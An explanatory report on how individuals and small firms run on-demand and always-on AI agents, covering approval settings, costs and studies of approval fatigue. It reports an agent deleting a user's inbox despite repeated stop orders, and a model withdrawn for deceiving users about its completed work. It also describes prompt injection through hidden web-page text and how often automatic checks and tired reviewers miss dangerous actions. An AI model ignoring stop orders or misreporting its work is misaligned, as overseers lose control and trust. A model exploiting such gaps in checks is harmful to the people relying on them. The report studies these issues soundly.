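# Autonomy and control when individuals and small businesses use AI agents

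## On-demand and always-on agents, and who runs them

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal a person has set. It might send email, edit files, fill in a web form or order groceries. An on-demand agent works only when a person starts it for a task and stops when the task ends. An always-on agent keeps running and can start work by itself, either on a schedule or in response to an event. In 2026, several large AI companies began offering always-on agents to individuals and small businesses.

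Anyone who uses an AI agent has to decide how much of its work to watch. That decision is separate from whether the agent is always on, though the two are easy to confuse because "always-on" sounds like "unsupervised".

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that reads some of this text as commands and passes them to tools, which are ordinary software with access to a browser, a mailbox or a disk. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action. A tool carries out the action, and the program adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or a person stops it.

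Suppose a plumber asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices. In the first round, the model requests a list of invoices more than thirty days old, and the accounting tool returns four. In the second, it searches the mailbox for the four customers and finds that one of them wrote last week to dispute the bill. It then drafts reminders for the other three and leaves the disputed invoice to the plumber. The model chose to do this after reading the search results, without a rule about disputed bills. Because it chooses its steps this way, a misreading in the second round can carry into every later round.

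ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, used screenshots of a virtual browser window to work out where to click and what to type. OpenAI says the screenshots also helped it change course after an error. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers or in the cloud. The paper describes a runtime that splits a request into steps and calls the tools, a model that the user can swap for another company's, and connections to the file system, the command line and the browser. OpenClaw can choose one step at a time or write a whole plan before it starts.

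### Three settings that people confuse

A person can set limits at three places in this cycle. They can control what starts it, whether a check comes between the model's choice of an action and the tool that carries it out, and which accounts and files the tools can reach.

An agent can start work when a person types a request or at a scheduled time, such as every Monday for a regular report. An event, such as a new message in a channel, can also start a task that the user described beforehand. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that tasks triggered by changes in connected apps became available on 29 September. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a message from another bot can also start work by Grok Bot, the AI company's agent.

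A person or an automatic check can approve an agent's actions, or the agent can act without approval. With a permission prompt, a person approves or refuses each action before the agent takes it. An automatic check is a second program or model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place. The ChatGPT desktop app offers all three arrangements. By default, ChatGPT edits files in its own workspace freely but asks the user before going online or working outside that workspace. In the second arrangement, an automatic review decides on these requests, though OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes. In the third, called "full access", ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands with a network connection, all without approval.

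An agent's reach is the set of accounts, files, money and people it can affect with the access it holds. Broad approval from a user does not necessarily widen that reach. In a company's ChatGPT workspace, a user's approval cannot override an administrator's restriction, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. Outside businesses can also limit an agent's reach. Soon after Meta released its Muse agent, a large online retailer blocked the agent from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

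The configuration for ChatGPT's default mode has separate lines for where the agent can write, when it must ask, and who reviews its requests. It limits writing to the workspace and names the user as the reviewer. Replacing the user with an automatic check does not change where the agent can write.

An always-on agent can still need its owner's approval for some actions. Anthropic announced one such agent, Claude Duet, in October 2026 for professionals and small-business owners. It runs on a computer in the cloud, checks the owner's mail and calendar every few hours and sends a briefing each morning, all without being asked. The owner must approve every purchase, and The Indian Express notes that Anthropic bars the agent from trading stocks or moving money between accounts even when the user agrees.

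A shopkeeper might open the ChatGPT desktop app, select full access and ask it to tidy a folder of old accounts. This agent is on-demand, because it starts only when she asks and stops when the folder is tidy. While it runs, it can alter any file on her computer without a permission prompt. She has less control over each action than the owner of Duet has over a purchase, although she started the work herself and may be sitting in front of it.

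The settings do affect each other in use, as Grok Bot shows. When a permission prompt comes up in a chat that the user has open, it waits for an answer. When a routine or trigger started the work, the prompt expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run, so an owner who is asleep has in effect refused. The expired prompt may offer to allow such actions in future. Accepting saves a rule but does not run the expired action. An owner who wakes to several expired prompts every day has an obvious reason to accept, so letting work start without the user can lead, a few weeks later, to letting actions run without the user's approval.

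### What keeps an always-on agent running

A heartbeat is a timed signal that wakes an always-on agent to check whether there is anything to do. Each beat runs the model even if nothing has happened, so Duet checks accounts only every few hours. Anthropic explains in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* that continuous checking would use up a subscriber's limits much faster. With a beat every three hours, the model runs eight times a day, and an urgent message can go unread for almost three hours.

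A scheduled job runs a fixed instruction at a fixed time, such as writing a sales summary at 8 a.m. on Monday. The person who wrote the job has already decided what should happen. After a heartbeat, the model has to decide whether anything needs doing, and it can get this wrong. Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic admits Duet can misjudge urgency.

Memory is the information that the program around the model saves from one run and supplies in a later one. In OpenClaw, Wang and colleagues distinguish working memory for the data of a single chain of reasoning, short-term memory for recent conversations, and long-term memory for preferences and accumulated knowledge. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it does not retain every detail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A limit that the user mentioned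 once in conversation may therefore be less reliable than a rule in the settings.

Standing access means the passwords, tokens or logins that an agent keeps between tasks. A token is a string of characters that lets software into an account without the password. A user's Grok Bots all share one cloud computer, so a login made for one bot is available to the others, and xAI warns that deleting a bot does not remove the browser sessions. Some makers hide the password from the model, as Anthropic does with Duet. This keeps the model from leaking the password, but an agent that is logged in can still act inside the account.

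Prompt injection is text planted in a message, page or file that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. It works because the owner's request and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent asked to summarise a web page finds hidden text telling it to disclose what else it knows, and does that instead. Grok Bot's automatic check considers the user's own messages when it judges an action, and xAI's *Use Grok Bot* states that text from an email or a web page does not count as the user's request. But the model still reads the planted text, so the protection depends on the check catching the action that follows.

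### The products, from July 2025 to December 2026

The first of these products to reach a wide public were on-demand. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (17 July 2025) announced an agent with its own virtual computer that could, for example, plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Isa Fulford, one of its developers, told Sequoia Capital that year that "every agent task is initiated by the user" and that later agents should do things for people without being asked.

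OpenClaw offered an always-on agent before the large companies did. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first version in November 2025, under another name. It runs continuously on a machine its users control, and they write to it through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. By the time Wang and colleagues wrote their survey, it had more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI.

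OpenAI's next step, ChatGPT Work, was still on-demand. The company presented it on 9 July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours, but a long run alone does not make an agent always-on. Meta's Muse drew millions of downloads in September, according to Business Standard, and OpenAI introduced its "dots" on 29 September. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. The dot then keeps working between conversations on its own cloud computer. Duet followed in October as a waitlisted preview for subscribers in the United States.

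At launch, OpenAI offered dots only on its more expensive plans and excluded individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, and to Plus and Pro subscribers in Europe, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). The company also claimed that dots were now less likely to ask again for permission a user had already given. The same release expanded what dots could reach. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, access to saved passwords through services such as 1Password, and a new view in which users can follow running tasks and stop them.

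The table places five of the products on the three settings as they stood in late 2026.

| Product | What starts the work | Who approves actions | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The user's messages, or the agent itself | Depends on the user's configuration | Files, command line, browser and apps on the computer that hosts it |
| OpenAI's dots | The user, or the dot as it pursues a goal | The user's own rules; explicit consent for password changes and permanent deletion | Its own cloud computer and the apps the user connects |
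| Grok Bot | The user, a routine, a trigger or another bot | An automatic check, and the user wherever a rule says "Ask first" | A cloud computer common to all the user's bots; the user's own machine only with permission |
| Claude Duet | The user, or a check every few hours | The user for purchases and other sensitive actions; an automatic check for the rest | A cloud computer and any of 6,000 or more apps, but no stock trades or transfers between accounts |
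| Claude Code | Normally a person | An automatic check or the person | Project files and commands on the programmer's computer |

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, uses the same automatic check as Duet, and Anthropic has made automatic checks its default. Like dots, Muse can act without waiting for a request, and it handles personal errands such as booking a table, which Duet does less well. Business Standard's launch report lists approval rules for dots but none for Muse, so Muse's position on the second setting is less clear.

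Nearly all of this information comes from the makers or from press reports of their announcements. It shows how they intend the controls to work. Finding out how often an automatic check lets a bad action through requires measurement.

### Three kinds of operator

The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it access and can switch it off. A single operator is one person who sets up, instructs and supervises the agent and also bears the consequences.

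The simplest case is a private person whose agent handles their mail, calendar and shopping. That person controls all three settings, so they don't have to negotiate with anyone, but no one else is there to notice a bad choice.

A sole trader, or a very small firm where one person looks after the agent, is usually a single operator too, but the agent can affect more people than a personal one. A business mailbox holds customers' addresses and disputes, and a message from it commits the business. Freelancers and small firms already use OpenClaw to research possible customers and audit their websites, so the agent's work reaches or affects strangers.

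The third kind is an organisation with a shared agent, which has one set of accounts and one memory and can take instructions from several people. Different people tend to control different settings. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, workspace settings and the permissions of the connected systems limit what an agent can reach, while the agent's author configures approvals. Actions that change something need a human's approval unless the author decides otherwise. In Grok Bot, a team's administrator can lock certain approval rules, and members can add only rules that make the agent stricter. Defaults matter more for shared agents because many members will never open the controls. In September OpenAI left dots off by default for its Enterprise customers, but dpa-AFX reported that by December they were on by default.

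Two partners in a bakery who both give orders to one agent, through one mailbox, have a shared agent and some of the problems of a much larger organisation. If twenty employees each have their own agent, those agents are not shared just because they work for the same organisation. Each has its own memory and logins, even under one administrator. Copying a Grok Bot through a public link does not create a shared agent either, because the link passes on the configuration but not the computer or the logins.

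## What each way of running an agent can and cannot do

The plumber who asked an agent to chase her unpaid invoices works alone, and her customers write to her about leaks and quotes. She could give the invoice job to an on-demand agent or an always-on one. If both run on the same model, can read her mailbox, calendar and accounts, and need her approval before sending anything, they differ only in what starts their work.

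### The job with an on-demand agent

The agent starts work when the plumber asks it, on Monday evening, to answer the weekend's enquiries and chase any invoice more than thirty days old. It can use that request, anything its memory holds from earlier sessions, and whatever it finds in her mail and accounts. It has no access to anything she never wrote down, such as her promise by phone that one customer could pay in the spring.

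The agent finds nine enquiries and three overdue invoices, and she reads the drafts as they appear. The second draft offers a customer Thursday, which looks free in her calendar, but she has promised to fit her sister's boiler that day. She types a correction, and the agent offers Friday in that draft and the seven that follow. She deletes the reminder to the customer who is paying in the spring. After half an hour, nine replies and two reminders have gone out and the agent stops. One reply goes to a woman who wrote on Saturday morning about a slow leak. She has waited more than two days and may have found another plumber.

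### The same job with an always-on agent

The always-on agent starts on Saturday, either when the message about the leak arrives or at the next heartbeat. It has the same records, plus the instructions the plumber gave when she set it up and the notes it has kept since. It drafts a reply offering Thursday and sends a permission prompt to her phone. She is under someone's sink when she sees a polite message to a customer with a leak, and she approves it. By Sunday night the agent has offered Thursday to three more people, and she has approved those messages because each one looks fine alone.

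The agent also compares her calendar with her accounts and finds a job from last month that she never billed. It prepares the invoice, and she approves it. Then it drafts a reminder to the customer who is paying in the spring, because the accounts don't record the reason for the delay. She can refuse at each prompt, change the agent's rules, or open the agent to see what it is doing. Otherwise, it works from its own reading of her records. By Monday the quick replies and the extra invoice have gone out, and four customers expect her on a day when she is busy.

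OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented the product in September 2026 with a real case of a forgotten invoice. According to the Hindustan Times, a dot noticed that an early tester had not submitted an invoice for a publication, prepared it, and submitted it after the tester approved. Nobody had asked the dot to check, but the tester still decided whether to send the invoice. An on-demand agent could have done the same work if the tester had asked whether any invoices were missing, but someone who has forgotten an invoice has little reason to ask. OpenAI chose the example, though, and it doesn't show how often a dot mistakenly reports an invoice as missing when the user sent it long ago by another route.

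### What on-demand use gives up

An on-demand agent cannot react while its operator is away. How much this matters depends on the job. A leak may need a response before Monday, but a quote for a new bathroom can usually wait until then, and an overdue invoice can wait longer.

On-demand use is also a poor way to watch for rare events. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gave two examples, an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a $300 drop in the price of a television a few weeks after the user bought it. In the second case, the dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A person could ask an on-demand agent about the television every morning, but the price would almost never have changed, and few people would keep asking.

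Some useful work goes undone because nobody thinks to request it. OpenAI's *At Holiday Extras, dots get to work before anyone asks* describes two managers at a British travel technology company. One received an unrequested report on a new app feature the day after its launch. The other's dot warned him that some API keys, the codes that let one program use another, needed to be retired, then searched his email for people the change might affect. OpenAI published this customer story to promote dots, so it leaves out unwanted reports. The company also has a data warehouse for the dot to search. A sole trader has thinner records, which limits what an agent can notice.

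Finally, an on-demand agent does not continue a job over several days by itself. ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours, but collecting an unpaid invoice takes weeks. The plumber sends a reminder, waits a week for payment, checks the bank and writes again. Each time, she has to remember to start the agent. If it has a memory, she may not need to explain the case again, but having to remember is often what she wanted to be rid of. A dot can keep track of the job, even when the user moves from one channel to another. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes that a user can start a project in ChatGPT and follow it up in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

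### What always-on use gives up

The plumber's example shows the first loss. On Monday evening, she corrected the mistake after two drafts, but on Saturday the same mistake reached four customers before she saw the pattern. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, described the general problem to Fortune, saying that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps (Goldman, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, 2026).

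If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of twenty correct steps is about 36% (0.95²⁰). If a person checks the work after every five steps and repairs any errors, each stretch of five has a 77% chance of being clean, and errors in one stretch do not reach the next. These figures do not predict how often real agents fail, because real agents catch some of their own errors and real errors tend to cluster. But they show why the length of an unchecked run matters as much as the quality of each step.

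An always-on agent also lacks the context that only its operator has, such as the promise on the phone. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate all messages to investors. The AI wrote good drafts, but it could not tell when an investor was losing interest and needed a different approach. Writing down more of this context helps, but people often don't know which facts an agent will need until the agent makes a mistake.

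The operator can also end up knowing less about the work. When the plumber reads nine enquiries herself, she learns that three people asked about heat pumps this week, but if the agent handles them, she learns this only if its summary mentions it. One of the Holiday Extras managers said that his dot relaxes him because it has probably covered anything he misses. That is a benefit, but a person who relies on an agent this way has less reason to keep track of the work.

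The operator then depends on the agent's own account of what it did. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better in this respect. An agent's memory can also be hard to inspect. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* found that at launch users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories. Disconnecting an app stopped new access but did not erase what the dot had already saved from it. A plumber whose dot had wrongly noted that she never works on Fridays could correct it in conversation, but she could not open the note to confirm the change.

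Always-on use also makes costs less predictable, because the agent spends money or allowance on work that its operator did not start.

### What a person's direction adds

The best evidence on what a present, knowledgeable person contributes comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and classified them as planning, such as what to do and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which file to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

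People who sit with an agent already let it make most of the decisions about how to do the work. In the study, each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. When an always-on agent finds its own work, it mainly takes over decisions about what to do, such as whether an invoice is missing or a customer needs a reminder. Users in the study mostly made those decisions themselves.

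The model also rated how well each user understood the task, from novice to expert. The rating had little to do with job title. An accountant who has never programmed would count as an expert if she could state exactly which rules a script must follow and spot the case it gets wrong. Anthropic then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupation group.

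| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, after the session ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task was nearly as useful as mastery. This suggests that the plumber's attention is more useful on tasks she knows something about. She knows her customers and prices well, so her corrections there are likely to be good, but she may have little to add by watching the agent compare internet tariffs.

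The study left out sessions that ran without a person, so it cannot show how the same tasks would have gone unattended. The company could not see what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone used the code. The expertise and success ratings came from the same transcript, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert. Tests also catch many errors in programming, but no such tests exist for a reply to a customer.

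### Early users' experience in 2026

Goldman's article of 23 February paired two accounts of always-on agents. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that his agent had done eight hours of work while he slept, reading a thousand pages, organising files, drafting three project plans and booking his travel. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described OpenClaw deleting her inbox while she ordered it to stop.

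Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the session record grew too long for the model. The program shortened the record, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools on his blog, reproduced her post and described her screenshot, which shows the agent continuing despite several messages telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end it.

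The two accounts are about different things. Diamandis listed finished tasks but did not show whether the project plans were any good. Yue started the agent's job herself, so her case is weak evidence against letting an agent start its own work. It is stronger evidence against stating an important limit only in conversation, and against being far from the machine when something goes wrong. In the same article, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe said he would let an agent scan messages or follow the news while he slept, but he was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback. Answering the plumber's enquiries is similar to the task he was unsure about.

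Always-on agents also showed less initiative in February than their admirers claimed. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that their OpenClaw agents very rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal unless someone explicitly told them how, and kept asking for instructions instead. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, but the agents still showed little initiative after an update fixed part of that problem.

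Products released in the autumn changed some of this. OpenAI's dots look for useful work without any such setup. Users can also put limits in the settings, where compaction should not remove them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes rules that sort a dot's actions into those it may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. Some limits do not depend on the user's rules. For example, a dot leaves transfers between financial accounts for the user to complete, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones*.

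The first reviews were favourable but based on brief use. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried dots for the launch on 29 September and preferred them to the other agents he had tested. His dot declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. These tasks are much closer to a small firm's paperwork than those in most demonstrations, but a person could hand nearly all of them to an on-demand agent.

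After only a few days with his dot, Voorhees wrote on 2 October that he was using it more and more (*OpenAI's Dots*, 2026). The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026) questioned the dots' reliability because they stumbled several times in OpenAI's own live demonstration. A Yahoo Finance reporter found in September that Muse sometimes made mistakes but generally worked well for average users, for instance when comparing products. The plumber would need to know how an agent performs when left in charge of customers for a month, which none of these reviewers had tried.

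### The cost of readiness

An always-on agent costs something even when nothing happens. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text and has nothing to do with login tokens. At every wake-up, the program sends the model its instructions, its notes and the recent record. OpenClaw's default in February 2026 was a wake-up every thirty minutes, or 1,440 in a thirty-day month. If each one sends 20,000 tokens and the model costs $2 per million input tokens, the sum is:

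1,440 × 20,000 = 28.8 million tokens a month

28.8 × $2 = $57.60 a month

The 20,000 tokens and the $2 are assumptions for this example. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so operators should substitute their model's current price. The cost is proportional to both that price and how often the agent wakes.

| Wake-up | Times a month | At $2 per million tokens | At $5 per million tokens |
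|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 1,440 | $57.60 | $144.00 |
| Every hour | 720 | $28.80 | $72.00 |
| Every 3 hours | 240 | $9.60 | $24.00 |
| Once a day | 30 | $1.20 | $3.00 |

These sums leave out the text that the model writes, which usually costs more per token than input. They also leave out caching, a discount for input that the provider has processed recently. Caching can cut the bill substantially, but providers store the text for a limited time, so an agent that runs every half hour may miss the discount.

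The idle cost is predictable, but the cost of the work that follows a wake-up is less so, because the agent resends the growing record at each step. An enquiry that takes ten steps at 20,000 tokens each adds 200,000 tokens, or 40 cents at the lower price. If a cold week brought the plumber fifty such enquiries about burst pipes, they would add $20 that she had not planned for.

A subscription replaces this bill with a fixed price and a limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots launched to few users partly because they need so much computing power. OpenAI said efficiency gains allowed it to bring dots to the cheaper Plus plan in December. At launch, conversations with a dot did not count against usage limits, but tasks that it passed to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, or to ChatGPT Work did. A dot can therefore use up an allowance that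 its owner wanted for something else. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers* reports that the allowances in December were only temporarily extended, and that Enterprise customers would start paying for dots on 14 January 2027. A routine that a sole trader builds around the present allowance may not fit within a later one.

### Scheduled tasks and other middle options

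The plumber can also use the scheduled and event-triggered tasks in ordinary ChatGPT, a middle option between starting every task herself and leaving an agent to find its own. Search Engine Journal reports that the events can come from Gmail, Slack or GitHub. She could have ChatGPT draft a reply whenever an enquiry arrives and list overdue invoices every Monday. The woman with the leak would then get an answer on Saturday if the plumber approved it, and the agent would not look for other work.

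A scheduled task could even have caught the forgotten invoice. The instruction "Every Friday, list the jobs in my calendar that have no invoice" is simple and would run four or five times a month instead of 1,440, but she would have to think of it first. Only an always-on agent has a chance of noticing a problem nobody has thought to describe, and it is hard to put a value on that chance.

Some scheduled agents run only while the user's computer is on. In February 2026, Willison noted that this was true of automations in the Codex app. Scheduled tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needed the computer awake and the Claude app open. If the computer was asleep, Cowork skipped the task and ran it when the computer woke. If a plumber's laptop stayed shut in a van all day, a task scheduled for 8 a.m. would run in the evening. That delay would be fine for Monday's invoice list but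 not for a reply to an urgent enquiry.

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has the same problem and usually solves it by leaving a small computer on all the time, though Diamandis's went offline for six hours. Dots, Duet and Grok Bot run on their makers' cloud computers, so the owner's machine can be off, but the owner's data and logins are then on a computer that someone else controls.

Another middle option lets the agent start by itself but restricts what it can do. A dot with no assignment does what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which it can read connected sources the user has permitted and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plug-ins or control a browser, and the user's rules cannot lift these restrictions. With these limits, the plumber's agent could still find the missing invoice on Saturday night. It could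 also still assume that Thursday was free, but the mistake would stay in its notes until the agent tried to act on them.

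## What human approval and automatic checks catch

Over the weekend, the plumber approved four messages offering a Thursday she had promised to her sister. She read every one, but she was answering prompts on her phone between two jobs and did not remember the promise.

### What a permission prompt asks of a person

A permission prompt usually shows only the action, but to answer it well, a person needs to know what the action will change, whether it fits what they asked for, and whether they can undo it.

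Programmers are often asked to approve a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of damage to files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. Similarly, suppose a shopkeeper tells her agent to send her accountant only the monthly totals, and the agent attaches a file that lists every customer by name. The approval prompt shows the right recipient and an ordinary file name, so she has no reason to refuse.

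*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much the wording of an approval prompt affects people's decisions. Eighty volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests in mail, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged twelve requests, six of which broke a limit the user had set.

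| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's limit and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

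With only twenty people per version, the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. The fall from 55% to 24% is much larger, but the fuller prompts took at least twice as long to answer, and even with the best of them, people let through about a quarter of the harmful requests.

These volunteers also had good reason to pay attention, because every second request was harmful. In ordinary use, harmful requests are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace. The other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, and OpenAI's automatic check refused seven of them. If the check was about right, a person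 would answer roughly a hundred prompts for each one worth refusing.

Someone who approved all 720 prompts without reading them would be correct 99% of the time, and each approval would let the work continue. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that builds up as a person answers many such prompts.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of approval fatigue. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

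Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
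| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught almost nothing that the check missed. Requiring approval from both a tester and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) and let the other 110 through.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may never have read the prompts closely.

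Anthropic makes the check, so it had an interest in the result. It also decided which commands counted as dangerous, and its article does not list them, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to recognise. The testers were not protecting their own work, and may reasonably have approved commands that they would refuse on a computer holding ten years of invoices. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more cautious.

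The objection about ownership applies less to the decline within sessions, because early and late testers were all working on code that was not theirs. However, the article does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at random, and people who reach their fiftieth prompt quickly may be people who click quickly. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a business owner would refuse a dangerous action, though it is good evidence that an action can be put to a user for approval without anyone reviewing it.

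### Fatigue in independent research

Developers outside Anthropic describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

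Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not clearly more careful when approving the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't explain the gap, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings make users more careful.

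In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that tools should not treat it as a lasting preference. Products such as Grok Bot offer to save an approval as a rule, but a person who accepts may only want the interruptions to stop.

A different kind of evidence comes from a simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when a guard program sends more and more of an agent's actions to a tiring reviewer. No human reviewers took part. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. After n requests, where n is more than 25, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

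1 − 0.02 × (n − 25), but never less than 0.2

After 45 requests the chance is 60%, and from 65 onwards it is 20%. Turan ran this model on 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the guard itself wrongly allowed some of them. Reviewing only some actions worked best because harmless requests no longer used up the reviewer's attention.

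Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Real people are not perfect for 25 requests, and nobody knows whether they decline at this rate. The simulation shows how extra prompts could make an agent less safe, but not how many prompts it would take for the plumber.

Fatigue may also build up over months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, reviews automation research going back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators lose skill and awareness as a machine takes over their work. They are then least prepared when they have to step in. The plumber who stops reading enquiries would slowly become a worse judge of the replies. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how large the effect is for people who supervise agents.

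Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies, including breaks, regular practice without the agent, and planting known errors in its output to see whether the reviewer notices them. An organisation can ask one employee to plant errors for another, but a sole trader who planted her own would already know where they were.

### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before it starts. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people click through individual prompts by reflex.

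The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If only about one prompt in a hundred deserves refusal, as OpenAI's sample suggests, a perfectly attentive person would approve about 99%. The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the right answer was known, such as the one with the testers.

Users may also reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as that it is too complicated, leaves something out or would take too long. That is still useful review, and a person's attention probably does the most good at this stage. Users see the plan once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done anything. They know best what they want, so they can judge whether the plan fits, and they can easily change it. When a prompt appears in the middle of a task, they have to judge whether a technical step is safe, often in a part of the work they have not followed. In Claude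 Code sessions, users already make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to the agent, so reviewing a plan fits the role they already take.

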